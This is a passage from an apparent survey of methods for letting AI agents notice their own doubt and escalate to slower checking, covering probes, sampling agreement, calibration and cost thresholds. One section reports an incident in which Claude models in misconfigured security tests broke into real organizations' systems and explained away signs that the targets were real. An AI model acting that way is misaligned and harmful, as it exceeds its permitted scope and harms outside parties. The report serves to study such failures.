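None of the models tested was among the strongest by October 2026, so current rates could be quite different. The study gives mixed evidence on whether better models notice more. GLM-4.7 interacted more often than its predecessor GLM-4.5 on Terminal-Bench (49.9 versus 35.2 percent) but less often on AppWorld (0.3 versus 2.5 percent).

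### Are such agents curious?

Engländer and colleagues call what their agents lacked *environmental curiosity*, the ability to recognize and investigate unexpected but relevant observations. They judge it entirely by behavior. Amayuelas and colleagues set a stricter standard based on how the agent works inside. They would call an agent curious only if it meets four conditions:

- It predicts how the environment will respond to its actions.
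- Its predictions improve during the task because of what it observes.
- It chooses actions partly for what it expects to learn from them.
- It keeps what it learned after the text it was reading is gone.

A fifth condition, that the agent chooses for itself what to investigate, applies only to open-ended work. On this view, most current agents fall short because they only sample different actions from a fixed model. An agent could open every planted file and still fail the test.

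The main objection is that language models do learn within a task. As the context fills with observations, their predictions about the environment can improve, even though the weights don't change. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this could satisfy the first two conditions, but reply that learning this way doesn't make the agent choose actions in order to learn, and that the improvement is lost when the context is gone.

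They also cite the planted-solution study as evidence that tool-using agents don't measurably improve their predictions from what they observe. But that study measured whether agents acted on a discovery, not what they predicted, so it doesn't support the claim directly.

A trigger needs only the first condition, though the second makes it more accurate. The database agent can notice that 40,000 differs from 200 without seeking out informative actions or remembering this update next month.

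### Noticing a contradiction and explaining it away

An agent can notice that something is wrong and still reach the wrong explanation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) disclosed that Claude models in misconfigured tests had gained access to systems at three real organizations. The prompt had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognized in all four of its runs that the target was real, but it never stopped for that reason, and in two runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then decided it was in a simulation, because it didn't recognize the genuine certificate authorities for its connections and took the date, 2026, as proof of staging, and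 it never revisited that conclusion. An internal research model also treated real systems as simulated for most of its run, but it stopped after realizing one of them belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise. Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison of the models. It also thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had made clear which systems were in scope.

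## Using the agent's uncertainty about its next action

An agent can also measure how uncertain it is about which action to take. This requires neither a log of past inputs nor a prediction of the result. Suppose the two date columns in the earlier example are called *closed* and *ended*, and the manager wants customers who left before 2024 marked as inactive. The database agent is about as likely to filter by one column as by the other.

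The main signals of such doubt differ in what they cost and how much access to the model they need:

| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost per action |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability, entropy or margin | The model's token probabilities, which some services don't return | Almost none |
| Confidence stated in words | Only the model's text | A few tokens, or one more call |
| Agreement among sampled actions | Only the model's text, and a way to tell whether two actions are the same | One more call per sample |
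| Probe on the model's activations | The network's internal numbers, and past actions labeled right or wrong | Almost none after training |

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

When the agent reaches the column name in its update statement, the model might give *closed* a probability of 0.55 and *ended* 0.45. The margin between the two most likely options is 0.10, and the entropy is 0.69, almost the highest possible for two options.

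But an action usually takes many tokens, and averaging their probabilities can hide the low one that matters. If the other 19 tokens of the statement each have a probability of 0.99, the average, computed from logarithms as usual, is 0.96. Using the lowest probability instead would reveal the doubt about the column, but would also raise an alarm when the probability is merely split between two ways of writing the same command.

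Reasoning changes what these probabilities measure. A model that has settled on *closed* in its chain of thought will write that name with near certainty, whether or not the choice was right. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the same Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a high answer probability pointed to a right answer when reasoning was off and to a wrong one when it was on. The 32-billion-parameter model showed no such reversal. The evidence is also indirect, because it comes from the weight given to answer probability in a formula that combines six signals.

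A designer can instead ask the agent how confident it is. *BrowseConf*, a 2025 method for web agents, uses the answer to decide how much more computation to use. However, *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted a 77 percent chance of success on tasks where they succeeded 22 percent of the time. Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews afterwards, although the difference was not always significant. Asking the agent to look for bugs in the work gave the best-calibrated estimates.

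The question also has to specify what the confidence is about. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) has the agent state the probability that the whole task will eventually succeed, because several actions may be right at any one step. Researchers can compare this number with a clear outcome, but it is harder to use as a trigger. An agent may expect to fail because the database connection keeps dropping, in which case thinking longer about the column won't help.

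### Probes on the model's activations

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect wrong tool calls. They gave 750 requests to each of 18 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and recorded the activations at the last token of each call. They fitted a logistic regression on 70 percent of the calls and tested it on the rest. The regression turns a weighted sum of the activations into a probability that the call is wrong.

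Yeats and colleagues measured the probes' performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong call gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. They excluded models that got 80 percent or less of their calls right, and for most of the remaining models, the probes' AUROC was above 0.80 at most layers. Probes worked best in the middle and late layers, and their AUROC was about 0.06 higher on 70-billion-parameter models than on models with around 8 billion.

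Many probes also scored above 0.75 on kinds of error missing from their training data. This is useful because ordinary software can catch a misspelled tool name but not a valid date column used in place of the right one. However, the samples were small. For a model that gets 10 percent of its calls wrong, the test portion has only about 22 wrong calls.

Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, used probes to predict whether an agent would fail at its whole task. They tested three small models on a crafting game and a simulated web shop, and compared the probes with a classifier of visible behavior, which used token probabilities, text length and error messages. After the agent's first action, the probes usually predicted failure at least as well as the classifier did at its best, which came two or three rounds later. With one model in the web shop, the probe became informative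 only after the second round.

Ruan and colleagues stopped runs that seemed likely to fail. With thresholds chosen to keep 90 percent of the runs that would have succeeded, they cut the number of generated tokens by 25 to 60 percent. A designer could use the same score to decide when to call a stronger model. In either case, false alarms accumulate over a run. If two checks each let through 98 percent of the successful runs, together they let through between 96 and 98 percent, depending on how many of the same runs they stop. Ruan and colleagues therefore chose the thresholds for all rounds together.

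A probe can score well without detecting the model's doubt. In *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), a probe predicted almost perfectly whether a model would ask a question or act. But a baseline that used only information from the prompt scored 0.93 to 0.99 on Qwen models, so the probe may have been picking up features of the request. A probe that predicts failure may likewise be responding only to the difficulty of the task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) tests for this by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task, and by adding a baseline that uses only the length of the run.

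Probes can also get weaker when a model reasons more. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses probes on the model's activations before it writes anything. In one test of gpt-oss-20b at high reasoning effort, a linear probe scored only 0.64. A small neural network recovered some of the loss, scoring 0.76.

### TrACE: sample again only when the samples differ

Sethi (2026), in *Don't Overthink It*, built a method called TrACE that uses nothing but agreement among samples. At each step, the agent follows this procedure:

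1. Sample two candidate actions from the model, with enough randomness that they can differ.
2. Find the most common action, ignoring differences in capitals, punctuation and spacing, and compute its share of the samples.
3. If the share is at least 0.75, carry out that action.
4. Otherwise, draw one more sample and go back to step 2. On reaching a cap of four or eight samples, carry out the most common action whatever its share.

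Suppose the database agent's first sample filters by *closed* and its second by *ended*. Each column has a share of 1/2, so the agent draws a third sample, which picks *closed*. The share of *closed* is now 2/3, which is still too low. A fourth sample also picks *closed* and brings its share to 3/4. The agent then runs the update using *closed*.

If the fourth sample had been *ended*, the vote would have been tied. With a cap of four, the agent would still have had to choose. With a cap of eight, it would have continued, but it could have reached 0.75 only if all four remaining samples had agreed. With a cap of four, the agent always draws either two samples or four, because if the first two differ, no action can reach 0.75 before the fourth.

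Sethi tested TrACE with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 50 school math problems from GSM8K and on MiniHouse, a text game in which the agent has to find an object in a house and put it somewhere. Sethi ran each of the 30 MiniHouse tasks three times.

| Method | GSM8K accuracy | Calls per problem | MiniHouse success | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no randomness | 78% | 1.00 | 36.7% | 5.87 |
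| Always four samples | 82% | 4.00 | 36.7% | 24.67 |
| TrACE, cap of four | 82% | 2.68 | 36.7% | 15.07 |
| Always eight samples | 84% | 8.00 | 36.7% | 46.93 |
| TrACE, cap of eight | 84% | 3.56 | 36.7% | 16.27 |

TrACE matched the accuracy of fixed sampling with 33 to 65 percent fewer calls. But on MiniHouse, a single answer per step did as well, so TrACE made more than two and a half times as many calls for no gain. Sethi suspects that the small model can't plan well enough for this task, no matter how many answers it samples. On GSM8K, TrACE's advantage over a single answer was two or three problems out of 50.

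Agreement was still somewhat informative there, since steps with agreement of at least 0.8 were more common in tasks that succeeded, and steps below 0.4 were mostly in tasks that failed. A designer could therefore use agreement to trigger something other than more sampling. TrACE's slow path only repeats its fast path, so it gives a more precise measure of what the model prefers. If the model picks the wrong column 60 percent of the time, the first two samples will both pick it 36 percent of the time, and adding more samples makes it more likely to win the vote.

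Sethi also notes that agreement is harder to measure when actions are open-ended. MiniHouse lists the valid actions at every step, but two database statements can look different and do the same thing.

### Calling an arbiter when the vote is close

Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, used disagreement among an agent's candidate actions to decide when to make an extra model call. Their method, CATTS, samples several candidates at each step, five in the main tests, and uses a language model to group those that mean the same. If the vote among the groups is close, CATTS calls the agent's own model again as an *arbiter*, which reads the web page and the candidates and chooses one of the candidates. Otherwise, the agent takes the most common action.

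Lee and colleagues measured closeness either by the entropy of the votes or by the margin between the two most common actions. With four samples, the possible splits score as follows:

| Split of the votes | Agreement | Entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3–1 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 2–2 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 2–1–1 | 0.50 | 1.04 | 0.25 |
| 1–1–1–1 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0 |

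By entropy, a 2–1–1 split is more doubtful than a 2–2 split. By margin, it is less doubtful, because one action is ahead.

On WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 web tasks, the success rate was 42.4 percent with majority voting, 42.8 percent when the arbiter was called at every step, and 47.9 percent when it was called only if the margin was small. On Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on real websites, the success rate was 20.2 percent with voting, 27.4 percent with the arbiter at every step, and 32.0 percent with arbitration triggered by entropy.

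These results are for the best threshold. Averaged over all the thresholds tried, CATTS scored 45.6 percent on WebArena-Lite. Majority voting was also a weak baseline on Online-Mind2Web, where a single sample scored higher (22.6 percent) and used less than a fifth as many tokens as CATTS.

Constant arbitration did worse because the arbiter sometimes overruled a nearly unanimous vote. The agent succeeded on 46.9 percent of tasks in which this never happened, compared with 35.0 percent of tasks in which it happened at least once. Longer and harder tasks give the arbiter more chances to do this, so the gap may overstate the harm. But Lee and colleagues also found that the arbiter did 4.4 points worse than plain voting on tasks with little disagreement, so a false alarm can reduce accuracy as well as waste time. On tasks with more disagreement, the arbiter did 4 to 6 points better.

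### IDPR: judging the quick answer before releasing it

In *When to Think Deeply*, He and Feng (2026) trained a controller to predict whether slow reasoning would improve on a given quick answer. In their system, IDPR, a math model first gives an answer of about five tokens. The controller then either releases this answer or discards it and calls a separate reasoning model.

The controller reads the question, the quick answer and a set of measurements, including the average token probability, the margin between the top two tokens and whether the answer has a valid format. From these it estimates Δ*Q*, the gain in quality from slow reasoning, and *C*, the cost of slow reasoning. It computes a switch score

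*S* = Δ*Q* − *λC*,

where *λ* sets how much cost counts, and calls the reasoning model if *S* reaches a threshold. The cost of the quick answer doesn't appear because the system has already paid it.

He and Feng trained the controller by running both models on the same problems and marking their answers automatically. Leaving aside penalties for bad formatting, each pair of answers gives one of three values for the gain:

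| Quick answer | Slow answer | Gain from slow reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1 |
| Both right or both wrong | | 0 |

The controller thus learns whether calling the reasoning model would help, which a confidence score doesn't measure. Even when a quick answer is very doubtful, calling the reasoning model is a waste if it would fail too. An agent that can also ask a person should do so in these cases, so its designer would need to treat "both wrong" separately from "both right".

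The test used 5,000 problems, half from GSM8K and half from a harder collection. IDPR sent 410 of them, or 8.2 percent, to slow reasoning. He and Feng compared IDPR with other ways of choosing 410 problems. The counts in the last two columns are calculated from the percentages they report.

| Problems sent to slow reasoning | Accuracy | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
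| None | 47.90% | 0 | 0 |
| Random choice | 46.76% | 55 | 112 |
| Smallest margin | 47.84% | 47 | 50 |
| Lowest average token probability | 48.22% | 87 | 71 |
| IDPR's choice | 48.92% | 111 | 60 |

IDPR chose best, but its net gain was only 51 problems, and each of these took about 50,000 extra tokens. On He and Feng's own measure of accuracy minus cost, IDPR scored slightly below never using slow reasoning (0.473 against 0.479). When the choice was random, slow reasoning spoiled twice as many answers as it corrected, so the reasoning model was worse than the quick one on a typical problem. This is a weakness in the setup, because IDPR succeeded partly by avoiding a poor slow path. The differences between these methods could change a lot with a stronger reasoning model.

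#### Does reading the answer help?

Many routers, such as Hybrid LLM and RouteLLM, choose a model based only on the question. He and Feng argue that the quick answer adds information such a router lacks. This is plausible, since a hesitant or garbled answer suggests that a question is harder than it looks. But they didn't compare their controller with a question-only router. All their baselines except random choice also use the quick answer's token probabilities, so the results show that the controller beats simple confidence rules, but not how much the quick answer contributes.

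Unlike the simple rules, the controller also had an input identifying which collection a problem came from. This may have helped it send more of the harder problems to slow reasoning. On the GSM8K half, choosing by token probability did slightly better than IDPR (61.04 against 60.96 percent), and IDPR's advantage came entirely from the harder half. Training the same controller without the quick answer and its measurements would show what they add.

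*Seer Self-Consistency* (2025) also uses quick answers, but it samples several for each problem and applies more slow reasoning where they disagree. This method doesn't need a controller trained on paired results.

### When every sample agrees on the wrong answer

Suppose the *closed* column records when the company closed a customer's last support ticket. The name fits the request so well that every sample uses it. TrACE stops after two samples, the margin is 1, and the token probability is close to 1. Unfamiliar inputs are especially risky in this way because the model applies a usual meaning that does not hold. The CoinRun agent had a similar problem, since its overall confidence stayed about the same after the coin moved.

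In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call such mistakes *self-consistent errors*. They sampled 15 answers to each factual question and counted an error as self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the model's default answer. As Qwen and Llama models got larger, other errors became much rarer, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly.

They then tested how well different signals separate errors from right answers. These are the AUROC scores for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions:

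| Signal | Errors that vary between samples | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Probability of "True" when the model judges its own answer | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Entropy over the meanings of sampled answers | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on a different set of questions | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Entropy is almost certain to fail on these errors, because they are defined as errors on which the samples agree. The drops in the other rows are more informative, because they show that these errors also look more like right answers in the model's probabilities and activations.

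A second model helps because models often make different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B made the same errors on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. The method needs the second model's activations, but that model doesn't have to be bigger, since even verifiers with 3 billion parameters improved the results. A second model would probably help the database agent less, because no model can learn from general training that this company uses *closed* for support tickets. Two models may well agree on the wrong column, so the agent would have to read the documentation, look at some rows or ask.

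Reasoning makes errors rarer but more alike. Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, turning on reasoning raised this chance from 0.38 to 0.51 in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 0.30 to 0.49 in the 32-billion-parameter one. The chance rose in all ten comparisons, across five benchmarks. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the sampled answers were right fell from 37 to 14 percent on average.

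Agreement was still a good signal with reasoning on, though slightly weaker. For the smaller model, its AUROC on MATH-500 was 0.92 with reasoning and 0.95 without. On the other benchmarks, it was 0.81 with reasoning and 0.87 without. Some of those benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses limit how well any signal can do.

### Calibration after reasoning training and on new kinds of question

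A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are correct. Plaut notes that language models are well calibrated until developers tune them for chat, and that more capable chat models are no better calibrated.

Reasoning training can have a similar effect. It usually rewards a model for a right final answer, regardless of its confidence. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three models on math problems and asked them to state their confidence on both math and unfamiliar kinds of questions, such as trivia and graduate-level science. They also tested their own method, RL-ARC, which rewards accurate confidence during training. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

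| Model and training | Calibration error, math | Calibration error, other questions | AUROC, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| With reasoning training | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| With RL-ARC | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| With reasoning training | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| With RL-ARC | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| Llama-8B, before | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
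| With reasoning training | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| With RL-ARC | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Ordinary reasoning training reduced calibration error on math, probably because accuracy rose toward a confidence that had been far too high. On the other questions, the error stayed about the same in one model and rose clearly in two, whose accuracy on those questions also fell. Lee and Lee's warning that such training can badly damage calibration is right for unfamiliar questions, but their own math results show the opposite.

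RL-ARC builds on a reward of *z* − (*z* − *c*)², where *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the model's stated confidence in its answer. A right answer with confidence 0.9 gets a reward of 0.99. A wrong answer gets −0.81 with confidence 0.9 but only −0.04 with confidence 0.2. The model also states its confidence in its reasoning. RL-ARC lowers the reward if this second confidence differs from *c* when the answer is right, or if it is high when the answer is wrong.

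For a trigger, AUROC (the last column) matters more than calibration error. RL-ARC cut Qwen2.5-7B's calibration error on unfamiliar questions from 0.50 to 0.16, but its AUROC rose only to 0.54, barely better than chance. A model that is right 47 percent of the time and always states 47 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but any threshold on that number would make it escalate either always or never. Qwen3-8B's confidence, with an AUROC of 0.69, is a more useful signal for a trigger.

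*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) also found that a larger reasoning budget can raise small models' confidence more than their accuracy on questions designed to mislead. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to estimate, before it reasons, how likely it is to solve the problem and, afterwards, whether its answer is right. Matching each estimate to its own target helped most on unfamiliar questions. Only the first estimate could also be used to trigger reasoning, because the second comes after the reasoning is done.

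Agreement may transfer to new conditions better than token probability does. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrated confidence on math problems in one group of languages and tested the calibration on another. The calibration error was 0.08 for a method based on agreement and 0.14 for token probabilities.

Changing the model can also invalidate a threshold. Althoubi fitted a combination of six signals on Google's Gemma-3 models and applied it to the Olmo-3 models. The combination still ranked answers well, but its calibration error was 0.34, compared with 0.10 for a combination fitted on Olmo-3. An operator who replaces an agent's model therefore needs to set the threshold again, even if the signal still ranks doubtful actions correctly.

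## Deciding when slower checking is worth its cost

The same level of doubt matters far more before an agent deletes data than before it reads data, so a rule for when to check has to consider how doubtful the agent is, how much damage an error would do, and how much time and compute the check would take.

Let *p* be the probability that the fast path errs on the current input, and *r* the probability that the slow path does. An error costs *L* and a check costs *c*, in the same unit, such as minutes of staff time. An agent that continues has an expected cost of *pL*. An agent that escalates pays *c* and may still err, so its expected cost is *c* + *rL*. Escalating is cheaper when

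(*p* − *r*)*L* > *c*.

The agent should escalate when *p* is greater than *r* + *c*/*L*. If a check costs 2 and the slow path errs 1 percent of the time, this threshold is 21 percent for an error that costs 10, 3 percent for one that costs 100, and about 1 percent for one that costs 10,000. An agent that uses one threshold for all actions will check trivial ones too often or dangerous ones too rarely.

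Cases where both paths err count toward both *p* and *r*, so they cancel out, leaving the chance that the slow path corrects a wrong action minus the chance that it replaces a right one with a wrong one. IDPR's controller learned to predict this difference.

### Two older versions of the rule

The rule is a simple application of the *value of computation*, a quantity from Russell and Wefald's work on metareasoning. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) defines it as the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of deliberating. Checking lowers the expected loss from *pL* to *rL*, so the value of computation is (*p* − *r*)*L* − *c*, and the agent should check whenever this is positive. If the agent would take the same action whatever the check found, the check has no benefit.

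An agent that can think in several rounds can apply the rule again after each one. *DeepJEPA* (2026) does this with a world model that can refine each prediction up to four times and stops when the expected gain from the next refinement is too small. This works if each round helps less than the one before; otherwise the agent may stop too soon. Suppose the documentation says that the *closed* column records "event type 7", and a second document explains the code. Reading the first document alone wouldn't help, so an agent that values one step at a time would never open it, even though reading both would tell it what the column means.

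*Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies the same reasoning to agents that operate graphical interfaces and notes that some checks require an action in the environment. In those cases, *c* has to include the action's side effects, such as the slowdown a test query causes in the live database.

C. K. Chow reached a similar rule in work published in 1957 and 1970 on machines that recognize printed characters and can decline to classify one. His rule is to reject a character when the probability of error exceeds the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error. For an agent, the full cost of a rejection is *c* + *rL*, since whoever takes over may also err, and this gives the same threshold as before. Chow showed that no other rule makes fewer errors at the same rejection rate, but his proof assumes that the true probabilities are known. If an agent's confidence only ranks its actions,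 its designer can't calculate the threshold this way and has to try several thresholds on past tasks and compare the total costs.

### A detector with many false alarms can still pay

Suppose 1 percent of an agent's inputs are unusual. A detector catches 90 percent of them and raises false alarms on 5 percent of ordinary inputs. The fast path errs on half of the unusual inputs and 1 percent of the ordinary ones. As before, *r* is 0.01 and *c* is 2. Out of 10,000 inputs, the detector divides them like this:

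| | Unusual | Ordinary | Fast-path errors | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 45 + 5 = 50 | 50 / 585 ≈ 0.085 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 5 + 94 = 99 | 99 / 9,415 ≈ 0.011 |

The fast path is right on more than nine in ten flagged inputs, because most of them are false alarms. Checking a flagged input reduces the expected loss by (0.085 − 0.01)*L*. At *L* = 100 this reduction is about 7.5, well above the cost of 2. At *L* = 10 it is only 0.75, so the agent should ignore the alarm. The reduction equals the cost when *L* is about 27.

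The total costs for 10,000 inputs also show when to drop the detector and check everything:

| | *L* = 10 | *L* = 100 | *L* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 1,490 | 14,900 | 1,490,000 |
| Check flagged inputs | 2,219 | 11,660 | 1,050,170 |
| Check every input | 21,000 | 30,000 | 1,020,000 |

Because unusual inputs are rare, reducing false alarms helps more than catching the unusual inputs the detector still misses. If the false alarm rate fell from 5 to 1 percent, *p* for a flagged input would rise to 0.24, and checking would be worthwhile even at *L* = 10. If the detector instead caught every unusual input, *p* would rise only to 0.092.

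The example optimistically assumes that the slow path handles unusual inputs as well as ordinary ones. If it erred on 40 percent of the unusual inputs, a check would save only 1.5 at *L* = 100 and would no longer be worth running. A designer therefore needs to measure *r* on flagged inputs, because an average over all inputs can greatly overstate how well the slow path handles them.

### Irreversible actions, delays and shared budgets

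When someone can undo an error, *L* is the cost of the repair plus any harm in the meantime. Otherwise, it is the full damage. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes records worth 5,000. Restoring them from a backup costs 10, and someone notices the mistake in time in 95 percent of cases. The average cost of an error is then 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 5,000, or about 260. If asking an engineer costs 30 and the engineer errs 1 percent of the time, the agent should ask when its chance of error exceeds about 13 percent. Without a backup, the threshold falls to 1.6 percent.

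The rule still understates the case for caution in two ways. It treats one loss of 5,000 the same as 500 losses of 10, although a small company might survive only the small ones. It also leaves out the benefit of keeping a choice open, since the agent can't restore the records once it deletes them.

Delay makes checking less worthwhile, because the cost of a check includes the harm done while the agent waits. Suppose an agent suspects that a new software release has broken a payment service, and it could roll back to the previous version. If the outage costs 20 per minute, waiting 15 minutes for an engineer costs 300. If a mistaken rollback would cost only 100, the agent should act at once, however unsure it is. Delay can also increase *r* if the situation changes while the slow path is running, as it did in Bailo's Doom experiment.

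Slower checking has another drawback in long tasks, because tokens spent reasoning about one step may not be available for later ones. *PORA* (Yan, Zhang et al., 2026) studied agents that choose between a short and a long reasoning allowance before each action. In two of its five benchmarks, the allowances were 128 and 1,024 tokens, and the whole task was limited to 8,192 tokens and 20 rounds. An agent that uses all 20 rounds and each allowance in full can choose the long one at most six times.

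To measure what longer reasoning is worth, Yan and colleagues copied the agent's situation and ran the task to the end twice, once with a short reasoning allowance at that step and once with a long one. Both runs used the same rule for all later choices. The researchers then trained a small controller to predict the differences in final success and total computation. The controller subtracts a penalty that grows as the remaining budget gets tight, and chooses the long allowance if the result is at least zero. Counting computation over the whole task matters because long reasoning can reduce the total, for example by preventing a wrong calendar entry that would take two more steps to repair.

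The table gives success rates in percent for the same agent with fixed and learned allowances.

| Task | Always short | Always long | Learned choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory questions, key-value store | 74.2 | 73.5 | 77.4 |
| Memory questions, vector store | 71.0 | 74.8 | 81.3 |
| Memory questions, running summary | 79.4 | 83.9 | 81.3 |
| Programming | 68.3 | 73.0 | 73.8 |
| Customer service | 70.0 | 70.0 | 72.5 |
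| Competition math | 91.8 | 95.0 | 95.4 |

Outside the memory questions, the learned choice beat constant long reasoning by only one or two tasks. Its clearer benefit was using about half as many tokens on programming. On the memory questions, Yan and colleagues report that PORA beat the best existing method by 17 to 33 percentage points. Most of this advantage comes from parts of the agent other than the learned choice, because the agent beat that method by 16 to 30 points even when it always used the short allowance.

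### What "When to Plan" measured

In PORA's tests, a language model chose between two lengths of its own reasoning. Labiosa and Hanna studied a choice between two options that differ more, the one-pass network and the separate planner described earlier. They trained the network on half of the 20 tasks in each environment, so the other half were unfamiliar to it. The decision rule learned by trial and error to minimize the total time spent planning and acting to reach the goal.

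The rule's inputs were the fast path's uncertainty score, the distance to the goal and its own previous choice, for the current moment and the three before it. In the puzzles, the uncertainty score was the entropy of the probabilities averaged across the four networks.

The table shows the average time per task for the learned rule and for the four strategies that always do the same thing. Lower is better.

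| Environment | Learned rule | Fast path | Short plans | Medium plans | Long plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing boxes | 24.3 | 133.0 | 306.1 | 44.7 | 59.8 |
| Key and door | 25.1 | 135.2 | 126.7 | 27.2 | 32.0 |
| Robot arm | 12.2 | 132.4 | 51.0 | 70.7 | 30.0 |
| Maze | 19.3 | 56.2 | 89.6 | 37.8 | 24.5 |
| Open navigation | 39.6 | 140.8 | 41.2 | 45.4 | 46.9 |

The rule used the fast path for 77 percent of its decisions with the robot arm but only 20 percent in open navigation. In the box puzzle, it combined the fast path with long plans, even though always making medium plans worked better than always making long ones. So the slow path that works best when an agent always uses it may be the wrong choice for an agent that uses it selectively.

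#### Which inputs mattered

Labiosa and Hanna then retrained the rule with one input removed at a time. They report returns, which are the times above with a minus sign. The average return fell from −24.1 to −36.8 without the uncertainty score and to −43.5 without the history. Removing the distance or the previous choice lowered it much less, to −25.7 and −27.0 respectively.

Most of these losses come from the box puzzle, where the return fell to −73.9 without the uncertainty input and to −110.7 without the history input. In the other four environments, the average return fell from −24.1 to −27.6 without uncertainty and to −26.8 without history. The box puzzle is also the only environment where some mistakes can't be undone, so these inputs may matter most when errors are permanent, but this is based on only one environment.

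History probably helps because a single reading can't show that the agent is stuck. A database agent that retries a failing command may be equally confident each time, so only the earlier attempts show that it's making no progress.

#### Noise, planning costs and a perfect planner

When planning became more expensive, the agent using the learned rule planned less often, but the proportions of short, medium and long plans stayed about the same. Labiosa and Hanna conclude that the agent learned when to plan but not how far ahead.

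They also made the environments unpredictable. At the lowest noise level, a random move replaced the chosen one 10 percent of the time in the puzzles, and the continuous environments had a similar disturbance. The share of fast actions rose from about 45 to 70 percent, while long plans fell from about 20 to 5 percent. This makes sense because the agent carries out each plan to the end without checking the environment along the way. With 10 percent noise, a 15-step plan has only about a 21 percent chance of running undisturbed. In the cost rule, noise increases *r*. An agent that could abandon a plan partway through would probably have less reason to switch to the fast path.

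The greatest limitation is still that the planner had a perfect model. That model was just as accurate on tasks unfamiliar to the fast path, so *p* − *r* was large where the uncertainty score was high. Labiosa and Hanna cite evidence that learned models handle unfamiliar situations better than fast networks do, but they didn't test a learned model. When both paths are the same language model, an unfamiliar input can make both unreliable.

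### Who should make the decision

Labiosa and Hanna use a separate controller to decide when slower checking is worthwhile. A router that picks a model before work begins, the model itself, or the user could also make this decision.

#### A separate controller

SOFAI's controller always lets the fast solver answer first. Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI*, tested it on finding routes through a grid where some squares and moves carry penalties. For each move, the controller does the following:

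1. It sets its trust in the fast solver to the solver's stated confidence or the share of its past moves that broke no rule, whichever is lower.
2. It accepts the fast move if this trust exceeds a *risk aversion* setting and the route so far has gone about as well as usual.
3. Otherwise, it divides the slow solver's expected running time by the time remaining. If the result is greater than 1, there isn't enough time, and it accepts the fast move.
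4. If there is enough time, it calls the slow solver when the expected gain in reward is at least as large as this time cost, after an adjustment based on past results.

To adjust, the controller replays some recent routes using only the slow solver. If the replayed routes turn out better than the originals, it calls the slow solver more readily in the future. It also occasionally chooses a solver at random so that it keeps learning about both.

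In one test, a fast solver that chose a quarter of its moves at random scored −453 on average, and the slow solver scored −208. SOFAI, which combines the two, scored −122 and took 70 milliseconds per route, against 236 for the slow solver. A combination can beat both of its parts when they make different mistakes, but it doesn't always. On grids with three penalized moves instead of four, SOFAI with the same kind of fast solver scored −104, worse than the slow solver's −40, although it took less than half the time.

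Raising risk aversion from 0 to 1 increased the slow solver's share of moves from 22 to 34 percent and cut broken rules from 1.75 to 0.94 per route. This setting serves as *L*, and the operator can change it without retraining either solver. According to *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence*, a separate controller also lets designers add or remove solvers without changing the others. The paper describes a version for planning problems in which the controller simulates the fast solver's plan and counts how many goals the plan meets. Where such a test exists, the agent doesn't have to rely on stated confidence.

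#### A router or a user setting

A router avoids generating a fast answer that it will throw away. Labiosa and Hanna describe one by Ong and colleagues that chooses between a small and a large language model. It was trained on preference data, which records which answers people liked better. Preference data doesn't measure how serious an error would be, so an operator still has to specify that.

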